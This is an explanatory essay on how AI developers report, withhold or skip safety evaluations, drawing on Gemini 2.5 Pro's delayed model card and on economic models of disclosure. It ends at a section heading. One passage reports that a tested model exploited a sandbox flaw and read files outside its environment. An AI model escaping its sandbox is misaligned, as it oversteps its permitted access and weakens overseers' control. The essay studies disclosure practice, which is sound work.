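# Reporting withheld and unperformed evaluations in AI safety disclosures

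## What safety disclosures report and what their silence can mean

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the leading American companies publish an account of the tests with some of their major releases. In an *evaluation*, someone tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing, in order to judge the model's risk. A *safety disclosure* is any document in which a developer, an evaluator or a regulator reports on that risk.

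Safety disclosures have gaps. Some are *withheld evaluations*, which the developer ran but did not report, or reported only in part. Others are *unperformed evaluations*, which nobody ran on the model in question. Both can look the same in a disclosure, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the gap. A regulator or an outside expert could ask to see a withheld result, whereas an unperformed evaluation has no result to see until someone runs the test.

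### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks by a wide margin. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". Google also did not publish a model card with the release. A model card, which many developers call a system card, is the safety disclosure that a developer publishes with a model. Outsiders that day could learn how well Gemini 2.5 Pro did at mathematics and code, but nothing about tests of its risks.

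On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) published the statement a week later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, when there was still no model card. If the spokesperson was right, Google had run some evaluations before the release, but it had not disclosed which dangers they covered or how the model had done. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no card because the release was "experimental", and that one would follow when the model went into production. TIME later noted that Google had by then given the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

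Fortune had also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test advanced models, had examined this one. Google did not answer. It had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, which made a test plausible but did not establish that one took place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks. Taken literally, "if at all" commits a company that used no outside testers to saying so publicly.

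Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Most of the card concerned training data, hardware and benchmark scores. It also listed the types of safety evaluation Google had carried out before release, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The card gave no results for the Framework evaluations, though Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". It did give results for five automated tests of more everyday conduct, but only as changes from an older model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of breaking Google's content policies in text conversations was 3.6% lower, in absolute terms, than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but the card did not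 give either model's actual rate.

The next day, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gave two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety testing, and still not have finished. Or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model left its "preview" stage. The card gives some support to the second explanation, since Google listed the Framework evaluations among those it had carried out before release. But Google listed types of evaluation, not individual tests, and a developer can truthfully list a type after running only half of its tests.

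On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results for specific evaluations. The new version also mentioned "third party external testers" for the first time, without naming them. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, none of Google's further technical reports up to June named them. At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google then confirmed to TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

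*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google statement that describes checks by the institute as part of the company's "development process", including for Gemini 2.5. On its own, the statement suggests that the institute checked the model before release, but TIME learned that the institute received it only after 25 March. Google did not give dates for the institute's work, so the company's silence on 9 April may have meant that a test was in progress, that one was being prepared, or that none was planned.

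OpenAI did the same when it released its Deep Research tool in February 2025. It said that it had tested the tool rigorously, and it published the safety report 22 days later, which happened to be the same delay as Google's.

### Evaluations and the documents that report them

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how much Claude would help someone trying to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete acquisition plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric that covered the key steps. The difference between the groups' grades estimates *uplift*, meaning what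 the model adds to what the internet already offers.

Many evaluations need no human participants. In a common cybersecurity test, the model tries to break into simulated servers and retrieve a hidden piece of information from each, and its score is the number of servers it breaks into. Content-safety tests measure how often a model's replies to sensitive questions break the developer's rules. Red teaming can show whether the safeguards hold when someone works hard to get around them.

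The *evaluator* is the person or body that runs an evaluation. Often this is the developer's own staff. At Google, people outside the team that builds the model run "assurance evaluations" and keep their test questions from that team so that nobody can train the model to pass. Developers also hire contractors, as Anthropic did for both participants and grading. Government institutes and independent research groups such as METR run evaluations too, usually on terms the developer has agreed to.

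Results reach the public mainly through model cards. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, these cards usually include basic model details, performance, evaluation results and other information relevant to risk. Some developers now also publish separate risk reports, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier Safety* directs readers to such reports for full results and to the model cards for summaries. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and referred to a Risk Report from the month before for the reasons. A result missing from a model card may therefore be in a companion document, so readers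 need to check there before concluding that it was not reported.

The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains how the company uses test scores to make decisions. Google defines *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. It sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model scores under the threshold, Google assumes that neither that model nor any it builds before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. If the model scores over the threshold, Google tests more often and speeds up its work on protections.

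On a new cybersecurity benchmark, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had crossed one such threshold, the alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. It judged that the model had not reached the critical level because it still failed most of the hard challenges, the ones Google considers similar to real attacks. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed data from the assurance evaluations and made the release decisions.

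Anthropic likewise presents its decisions as resting on tests. It wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that testing had informed its decision to deploy the model under a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Its case for releasing Claude Opus 5 rested partly on evaluations of another model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had shown no new worrying properties.

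The step from score to conclusion also draws the most criticism. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that developers publish results that often look strong and usually fail to explain why those results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. That objection is fair for many reports, but less so for Google's cybersecurity section, where the company at least named the challenges it thought decisive. Readers can debate whether 4 hard challenges out of 12 is a comfortable number because Google published it.

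### Whether an evaluation took place, and how much of it is public

Two questions sort the cases above. Did anyone run the evaluation on this model? And how much of it did the developer publish?

The words "on this model" matter because one product name can cover several versions. By 9 May Google had two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one from March and one from May. It repeated a subset of the cybersecurity evaluations on the May version. Under the other headings (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; the automation of AI research; deceptive behaviour) it entered "N/A" and argued that the May version was unlikely to reach a critical level because the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds. That argument may well be sound, but Google had still not performed on the May version some evaluations that it had performed on the March version. *Evaluation Cards* (2026),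 a proposal for reporting evaluations, includes questions about whether the published results come from a version other than the released one, and whether anyone ran the evaluation on an earlier version and left it unreported.

An evaluation can also be incomplete. Google used a benchmark of seven research-engineering tasks to measure how much the model could speed up AI development, but left out two tasks because they require internet access, which it does not allow in such tests. Google disclosed the omission. If it had reported only the average score, readers would have assumed that the score covered all seven tasks.

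A developer can publish any or all of an evaluation's existence, method, result and interpretation. All four were public for the cybersecurity benchmark, while the 16 April card disclosed only that the Framework evaluations existed. For its assurance evaluations, Google published an interpretation, "low violation rates", without the rates. A developer can also add to a disclosure later. Google's 9 May card still described its findings on deceptive behaviour as "high-level" and promised the details in a paper, but an update a few lines further down recorded that the tests had since been published in one.

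The 9 May card also contains two easily confused statements about weapons risks, neither of which gives any findings. In the first, Google wrote that it tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks both internally and through outside testers, but would report only on the internal tests. The outside tests therefore took place, but their findings stayed private. In the second, Google wrote that its internal programme had no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks, although the outside testers did include chemistry. Here Google was disclosing that it had not run a test, rather than withholding results.

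Put together, the two questions yield six statuses.

| Status | Did anyone run it on this model? | What the public has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Yes | Existence, method and result, usually with an interpretation | Google's cybersecurity benchmark, with the number of challenges solved at each difficulty |
| Partly withheld | Yes | Existence, and part of the method or result | The content-safety tests in the card of 16 April, which show only the change from an older model |
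| Result withheld | Yes | Existence, sometimes the method | The outside testers' work on weapons risks, which Google mentioned and did not report |
| Existence withheld | Yes | Nothing | The UK AI Security Institute's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, until Google confirmed it in August 2025 |
| Declared unperformed | No | A statement that nobody ran it | Google's open-ended internal assessment of chemical risks |
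| Status unknown | The reader cannot tell | Nothing, or too little to settle the matter | Dangerous-capability tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at its release |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a technical safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". This explains the missing report but leaves open whether OpenAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities and withheld the results, or had decided that a model weaker than its best ones didn't need such tests.

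The first five statuses describe whether an evaluator ran a test and how much of it the developer published, while "status unknown" describes what a reader knows. The same evaluation can therefore have a known status for one person and an unknown status for another. When Fortune asked its question in April 2025, Google and the UK AI Security Institute knew whether any test was under way, but the newspapers and parliamentarians did not. What the public knew changed in August, which did not require any change in the evaluation itself.

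Nobody outside can recognise a case of withheld existence until the developer, the evaluator or a leak reveals the test. Before then, the public sees the same silence as if nobody had run the test or mentioned it, so the fourth row of the table can only be filled in afterwards. The developer can end this uncertainty at any time with one sentence, without revealing the result. "We ran this and are not publishing the findings" moves an evaluation from unknown to withheld, whether the findings are dangerous or merely embarrassing, and "We did not run this" moves it to declared unperformed, whether the test was too expensive or seemed unnecessary. Readers still have to trust the developer's word, but they have a definite claim that someone could later check.

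Summaries tend not to distinguish between evaluations that went unreported and evaluations that were never performed. In its table of human uplift trials, the Future of Life Institute entered "None" for six developers other than Anthropic, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That is a fair record of what the institute found, but a search of published documents cannot establish that the six companies ran no such trials.

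The same caution applies on a much larger scale to the Chinese industry. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, and for only nine of those was it available by launch day. It did not count general assurances that a developer had evaluated a model or trained it for safety. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, but allowed that the companies could have run tests in private. Nearly 95% of the releases therefore belong in the last row of the table, and the count cannot show how many of those models anyone tested.

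## What a reader can infer from a missing result

Of the Chinese models that SemiAnalysis reviewed, 813 have no safety disclosure. The disclosure for Gemini 2.5 Pro had gaps. A company choosing a model, or a regulator choosing which developer to question, still has to guess what the missing results would show. Economists have studied such guesses since the early 1980s, usually in cases where a seller knows how good a product is and the buyer does not. The buyer should assume anything from the worst to something only a little below average, depending mostly on whether the buyer knows that the seller has checked the product's quality.

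### When the buyer knows that the seller has the evidence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the strictest case with boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may print the exact number on the box, a vaguer true statement such as "at least three apples", or nothing. The seller can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If an unlabeled box held three apples, the seller could have printed "at least three" and charged more for it. The same is true of every number above zero, so the buyer should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. By the same reasoning, a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six.

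A seller who expects buyers to reason like this gains nothing by being vague. The seller of a full box will label it. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 labels the box too, and so on down to the empty box, whose seller has nothing to gain either way. Economists call this *unraveling*. Grossman admits that the result is fairly obvious with many competing sellers, but he showed that it also holds for a monopolist who deals with the buyer only once.

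Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but may not falsify them. The salesman can always report everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than full disclosure would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had reported everything. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman held back is unfavourable.

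Missing results are common, but they would be rare if AI developers and their readers behaved like this, and each one would mean the worst possible score. It would have been absurd to conclude from Google's 22 days without a model card that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed every test. The reasoning fails because of what both economists openly assume about buyers. Grossman assumes they know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom assumes they can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he concedes is an extreme idea of what buyers can check.

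### When the seller may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the earnings themselves. He proposed that investors do not know whether a manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, derived an equation for how bad the news must be before the manager withholds it.

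The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Imagine 100 developers, each with one model. Each model has a safety score between 0 and 1, where higher is safer and all values are equally likely. 75 developers have tested their model and know its score. The other 25 have not, and cannot prove that they haven't. Whether a developer tested is unrelated to how safe its model is. A developer that tested can publish its true score or stay silent, and every developer wants readers' estimate of its model's score to be as high as possible.

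Suppose readers initially assign each silent developer the average score, 0.5. Every tester with a score below 0.5 then does better by staying silent. The silent group now consists of the 25 untested developers, whose models average 0.5, and 37.5 testers, whose models average 0.25. The group's average is 0.35, and readers who work this out lower their estimate to match. Testers with scores between 0.35 and 0.5 now prefer to publish, which leaves 26.25 silent testers and lowers the group's average to about 0.334. After a few more rounds, the average settles at one third.

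To get there directly, write p for the share of developers that tested and t for the score below which a tester stays silent. At the threshold a tester is indifferent between publishing t and accepting the readers' estimate for silence, so the two must be equal:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The top line adds up the scores of the untested, who average ½, and of the hiding testers, who average t/2. The bottom line is the size of the silent group. Multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

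t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

With p = 0.75 this is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 1/3. Jung and Kwon's general equation, restated in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012), gives the same answer. In that equation, the odds that a manager has no information, multiplied by the fall in the estimate from the original average to t, equal the average amount by which values fall short of t. In the example both sides equal 1/18.

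At the threshold of 1/3, half of all developers report no result. Of these 50, 25 did not test and 25 withheld scores below 1/3. Readers give all 50 an estimate of 1/3, which is too high for the models with withheld scores, since they average only 1/6. Because those low scores bring down the shared estimate, readers underrate the models of honest developers that have no result to report, which average 1/2.

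The mixture changes with the share of developers that tested.

| Developers that tested | Testers hide scores below | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Silence is weak evidence of a bad result when only half of developers have tested, because most of the silent ones have no score to report. If 99% have tested, few developers are silent, and those that are silent are nearly always hiding a bad result. Readers therefore need to know what share of developers have tested before they can infer much from one developer's silence. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski stress that Dye's model assumes the market knows this share, but readers of AI safety disclosures generally do not.

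A developer may also have run a test and learned nothing from it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces only good results, so buyers who hear nothing cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. They therefore think somewhat better of a poor product than it deserves. Similarly, even a reader who knows an AI model was tested cannot be sure there is a clear result to ask for.

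### What a "tested" label adds

Suppose every developer in the example truthfully states whether it tested its model. Readers then know that each of the 75 testers has a score, so Grossman's argument applies to them again. If readers assume a silent tester scored 0.5, testers above 0.5 publish and the rest average 0.25. If readers lower their estimate to 0.25, testers above 0.25 publish and the rest average 0.125. This continues until every tester with a score above zero publishes, which restores full disclosure. Readers can also distinguish the 25 untested developers from testers who withhold their scores, so their estimate for the untested developers rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

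A statement that a test was not run helps the reader only if it is true. If readers assume a score of 0.5 for an untested system, a developer whose system scored 0.1 has a strong reason to claim it never ran the test. The claim "we did not run this" therefore most needs checking, and it is also the hardest to check, because an outsider would have to establish that no record of the test exists. Company records, contracts with outside testers and staff testimony could all expose a false claim.

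The same problem arises when security prevents some developers from publishing. Suppose 100 developers have all truthfully said "tested", but genuine security reasons prevent 25 of them from publishing, whatever their scores. The other 75 are free to publish but can pretend that they are not, and readers cannot tell the two groups apart. The equation and threshold are the same as before, with the barred developers in place of the untested ones. The 75 therefore publish scores above 1/3 and hide the rest. That leaves 50 developers silent, 25 of them because their scores are low.

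A "withheld" label needs a stated reason, and someone has to check that reason. If a reviewer who has seen the result publishes an attestation that releasing it would be dangerous, readers can distinguish developers that cannot safely publish from those hiding a low score. A developer hiding a low score then has to convince the reviewer that publication would be dangerous, publish the result, or accept that readers will assume the worst.

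The example assumes that the bar on publishing is unrelated to the score, which favors the barred developers. This assumption is doubtful for tests of help with biological weapons, because a finding that a model gives a novice a great deal of help is more dangerous to publish than a finding that it gives none. So even a genuine security reason for withholding a result can be evidence that the result was bad, and readers who give such a developer the average estimate will be too generous. A reviewer who confirmed the reason without giving any view of the result would not solve this problem.

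### The incentive to test

We have assumed so far that the number of developers that tested is fixed. But developers decide whether to test, and disclosure rules affect that decision, sometimes by discouraging testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) states in its abstract that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

In the example without labels, a developer that tests can expect an average estimate of 5/9. One time in three it hides its score and gets 1/3, and two times in three it publishes a score that averages 2/3. A developer that does not test gets 1/3. Testing raises the expected estimate by 2/9 because the tester can publish good results and hide bad ones, while readers cannot tell an untested developer from one hiding a bad result. With truthful labels and full disclosure, both developers' estimates average 1/2, so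 testing no longer improves a developer's expected standing. If testing costs anything, a developer that cares only about its standing will skip it and say so.

A legal duty to publish results can give firms a reason not to test. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller under a duty to disclose can avoid liability either by disclosing what it learns or by not learning it. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) conclude that mandatory disclosure is better for any given amount of information that firms have, since consumers can use the information. But firms gather more information about risks when they may keep quiet about unfavourable findings, and this can make voluntary disclosure better overall.

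However, more testing is not always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that disclosure should be mandatory for sellers. Testing can be wasteful in the example because readers' estimates average 0.5 across all 100 developers however many of them test, so a developer that pays for a test improves its own standing at the expense of others. Shavell distinguishes such foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. A safety evaluation can provide the second kind, because a developer that learns of a weakness can add safeguards or delay the release. Since a dangerous model can also harm people who never chose to use it, too much testing seems a smaller worry here than too little.

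What a reader can infer from a missing result depends on what the developer knew before deciding whether to test. If developers know no more than their readers, "untested" is neutral news, as in the example. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* examines owners who already know more than buyers before they investigate, and finds that mandatory disclosure then no longer gives the best possible outcome. AI developers are surely in this position, since they have watched the model during training and have the results of its predecessors. A developer that expects a bad score has more reason than others to skip the test, so readers should rate an untested model below average, though nobody has measured how far below. This restores some of the incentive to test that truthful labels remove. A regulator can also require the test itself, which is why Matthews and Postlewaite go on to discuss mandatory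 testing laws.

### How sceptical readers are in practice

All these models assume that readers reason correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer they guessed, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. Senders could not lie, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so the game met the conditions of Grossman's model. When the sender said nothing, a fully sceptical receiver should have guessed 1, while one who ignored the sender's motives would have guessed 3.

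Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on what senders had withheld. According to a VoxEU column about the research, policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

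In the example with 100 developers, if credulous readers never revised their first estimate of 0.5, 37.5 testers would hide their scores instead of 25, and readers would overrate the silent group by 0.15 on average. Laboratory subjects playing for small sums may not behave like regulators or specialist journalists. But the finding about feedback is troubling for AI, because readers of safety disclosures rarely learn what a particular silence concealed. Even Google's belated confirmation that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro included no result.

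In medicine, researchers were able to identify unpublished antidepressant trials because drug companies seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must tell the agency about their trials and submit the results, whether or not a journal publishes them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about each trial. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that presented the outcome as positive, and only 3 were published as negative.

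A doctor who relied on the journals would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive. The FDA had data on 74 trials and judged 51% of them positive. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Of the 23 trials missing from the journals, 22 were unfavourable, so a doctor who knew that a trial had taken place but could not find it would have been right to expect an unfavourable result. But doctors did not have a list of the trials. Turner and colleagues could see from the FDA's files which trials had taken place, as a reader can see from the "tested" label in the example that a test was run.

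The comparison with AI has limits. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, whereas an AI developer publishes its own system card without needing an editor's consent. A list of trials would also not have been enough to correct the 11 that appeared as positive, because readers needed the FDA's judgement of the same data.

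### Where AI developers depart from the models

Readers of AI safety disclosures usually do not know whether a test took place, so they are closer to Dye's investors than to Grossman's buyers. But Dye's model is also too simple for them, because it has one piece of information and AI developers run many tests. Milgrom considered a salesman with a known number of facts and a buyer who can take in only some of them. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. This protects the buyer only because the buyer knows how many facts there are, whereas a developer that reports five good results may have run five tests or fifty. Milgrom suggested studying a seller who has an unknown number of facts, but did not do so himself.

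Developers also choose the form of their tests. According to *Test Design*, when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Google's alert thresholds can work as pass/fail tests if readers see only that a model stayed below a threshold. A model that barely passes then looks the same as one that passes easily, and no result is missing to make readers suspicious.

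AI test results cannot always be ranked from worst to best. Grossman ranks products by what buyers would pay for them, so all buyers agree on which result is bad. But a high score on a test of hacking ability would worry a regulator and might attract a security firm. A developer might withhold the score to avoid alarm or publish it to win customers, so a reader who does not know which audience the developer has in mind cannot tell whether a missing score was high or low. Some customers may also not care about the result. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which suggests that it did not expect many users to leave over a missing safety report. A developer that loses nothing by withholding its scores has no reason to publish them, even if they are good.

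Grossman warns that his theorem fails when information is difficult or expensive to communicate or check. A doctor, for example, could hardly explain his work on ulcers to a patient who hasn't had several years of medical school. Someone may also misuse the published details of a weapons test. When quality is too hard to demonstrate, Grossman's seller can offer a warranty instead. A car buyer doesn't need to understand the engine if the manufacturer pays for every breakdown. Warranties work poorly for the gravest AI risks, because the victims may have no contract with the developer and the damage could exceed what it can pay.

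In one way AI developers have more reason to be open than the sellers in these models, who deal with each buyer only once. A developer releases several AI systems a year, and outsiders may later learn that it withheld a result. Jung and Kwon describe a case in which investors hear bad news from another source, and the manager then discloses information showing that things are not as bad as they feared. The disclosure reassures them but also reveals that the manager had been withholding it. An AI developer would reveal the same thing about itself if it answered an outside researcher's alarming finding with a milder result from months before.

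Grossman doubted that laws should force sellers to disclose. He argued that a buyer who wants a few specific facts can ask for them and infer from a refusal that the answer is unfavorable. A broad duty to reveal everything material leads sellers who fear lawsuits to disclose so much that buyers can no longer tell which seller is good. But he allowed that such laws appear to help when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Many readers of AI safety disclosures are in that position. They cannot ask about a test they have never heard of, or be suspicious when it is missing.

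## Withheld evaluations and the reasons for withholding them

A developer can withhold an evaluation's existence, method, test items (the questions or tasks themselves), score or conclusion. A good reason for withholding one of these rarely justifies withholding the others. For example, a question about making a pathogen may reveal part of the procedure, but the number of questions in the test would not help anyone make one. If readers know the stated reason, they can check whether it fits what is missing and whether it still applies, without seeing the withheld material.

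| Reason | What it can justify hiding | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Test items, parts of the method, occasionally the score | Until the details are harmless, which may be never |
| The developer's own security | How safeguards work and which attacks came close | While the safeguards are in use |
| Classification | Whatever the government has classified, possibly every layer | Until the government declassifies it |
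| Trade secrets | Private test items and parts of the method | While a competitor could still profit |
| A third party's confidentiality | Names, personal data and material the third party owns | Until it consents or the agreement ends |
| Keeping questions out of training data | Test items | Until the test is retired |
| An unpatched vulnerability | The attack, and sometimes the name of the model | Until there is a fix, or until a fixed date |
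| Embarrassment or politics | Nothing | No time at all |

### Dangerous details

An *information hazard* is the danger that publishing true information helps someone cause harm. Publishing tests for weapons capabilities routinely carries this danger, because a realistic question about making a weapon has to contain information that a weapon-maker could use.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an example of how to publish a test question with sensitive details withheld. The question comes from an imaginary "Bioweapons Agent Modification Evaluation" and asks for a detailed protocol for genetically modifying a pathogen to enhance one of its characteristics. The word "redacted" replaces the pathogen and the characteristic, but the rest of the question is legible. The answer must give the genetic targets, the laboratory steps, the safety precautions and a way to verify the result, and the model may assume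 a high-containment laboratory with standard equipment. Nearly all of the sample answer is redacted, though most of the larger gaps are labelled with their size, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. According to a note, the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and its level of technical detail is typical of the test.

From this, a reader can tell that the test demands long written protocols, which are much harder to produce than a choice among four options, and that the example is neither unusually easy nor unusually hard. But the reader cannot judge whether the "high-scoring" answer would work in a laboratory, and grading is a weak point in such tests. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concedes that the automatic scoring of one DNA-design test may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not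 work. *STREAM* addresses this problem by letting a developer show the hidden material to an independent body, which then publishes a statement about it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed who should see which parts of a biological test. Its *Issue Brief* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. The public would get the research question, the general field, the type of test, the expertise of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. It would also get an example question with the hazardous words removed, and full results on any benchmark that is itself public.

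A trusted network gets the detailed methods, a closer interpretation of the results, and the full threat model, which describes who might attack and how. The network can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors. The last tier covers training data, private question sets and exploitable weaknesses in a particular model. Only those who need this material to guard against the risk should see it, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

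The brief dates from March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, and describes itself as preliminary. Its default is to share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will do no harm. The Forum also counts *attention hazards* as harm, where a report gives away no dangerous detail but alerts people to a way of misusing AI. This category is so broad that a developer could apply it to almost any bad result. Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model's performance for a test, for example by giving it extra tools, but the experts did not reach a consensus. The brief therefore puts these details in the trusted tier and suggests that developers might publish the number of hours they had spent.

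### Classified, proprietary and confidential material

By classifying nuclear information, the government has often settled in advance whether it can be disclosed. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on early tests in this area. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier, a program that distinguishes dangerous conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones such as engineering coursework.

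The NNSA and Anthropic could not share everything with each other, because the NNSA had to keep certain information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They therefore generated hundreds of artificial test cases from the NNSA's example prompts and tried the classifier on those. Anthropic disclosed the test, named the NNSA as its partner, outlined the method, and gave its view that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance", while some of the underlying material remained secret.

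The newest system cards are less clear about nuclear risk. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contents of Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 and of the September card list only chemical and biological evaluations. On 27 February, after the first card and before the other two, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) pointed to the order's possible effects on the joint nuclear work.

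The tests may have ended with the order, or they may have continued in private. Anthropic may also have decided that nuclear risk no longer belongs in a system card, since the weapons thresholds in both later cards concern only chemical and biological weapons. A reader cannot tell from the headings which explanation is right. Anthropic publicised the partnership, so classification would hardly prevent it from adding a sentence on whether the tests still take place.

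Trade secrets cover whatever a competitor could copy, which in an evaluation mostly means private question sets and the techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. They do not cover a score, because a competitor cannot build anything from it. Even for training data, where commercial secrecy is strongest, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer may wish to say publicly that it excluded a subject such as virology.

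A third party's confidentiality usually justifies even less withholding. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic identifies the tester only as "a partner" but still discloses the finding, which it rates as low in severity. Developers also write many of these confidentiality terms themselves. A company can ask for permission to publish the existence and outcome of the work when it signs a contract with a tester, so an agreement it drafted is a weak excuse for withholding them.

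A developer has better grounds for withholding details of its own defences. Anthropic names the kinds of protection it uses for dangerous biological knowledge, including real-time classifiers, a bug bounty and controls against theft of the model, but omits most details of how they work, which would help people get past them. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". This omission is harder to assess because, without a title, readers cannot tell whether the appendix was withheld for security or for another reason.

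### Reasons that expire

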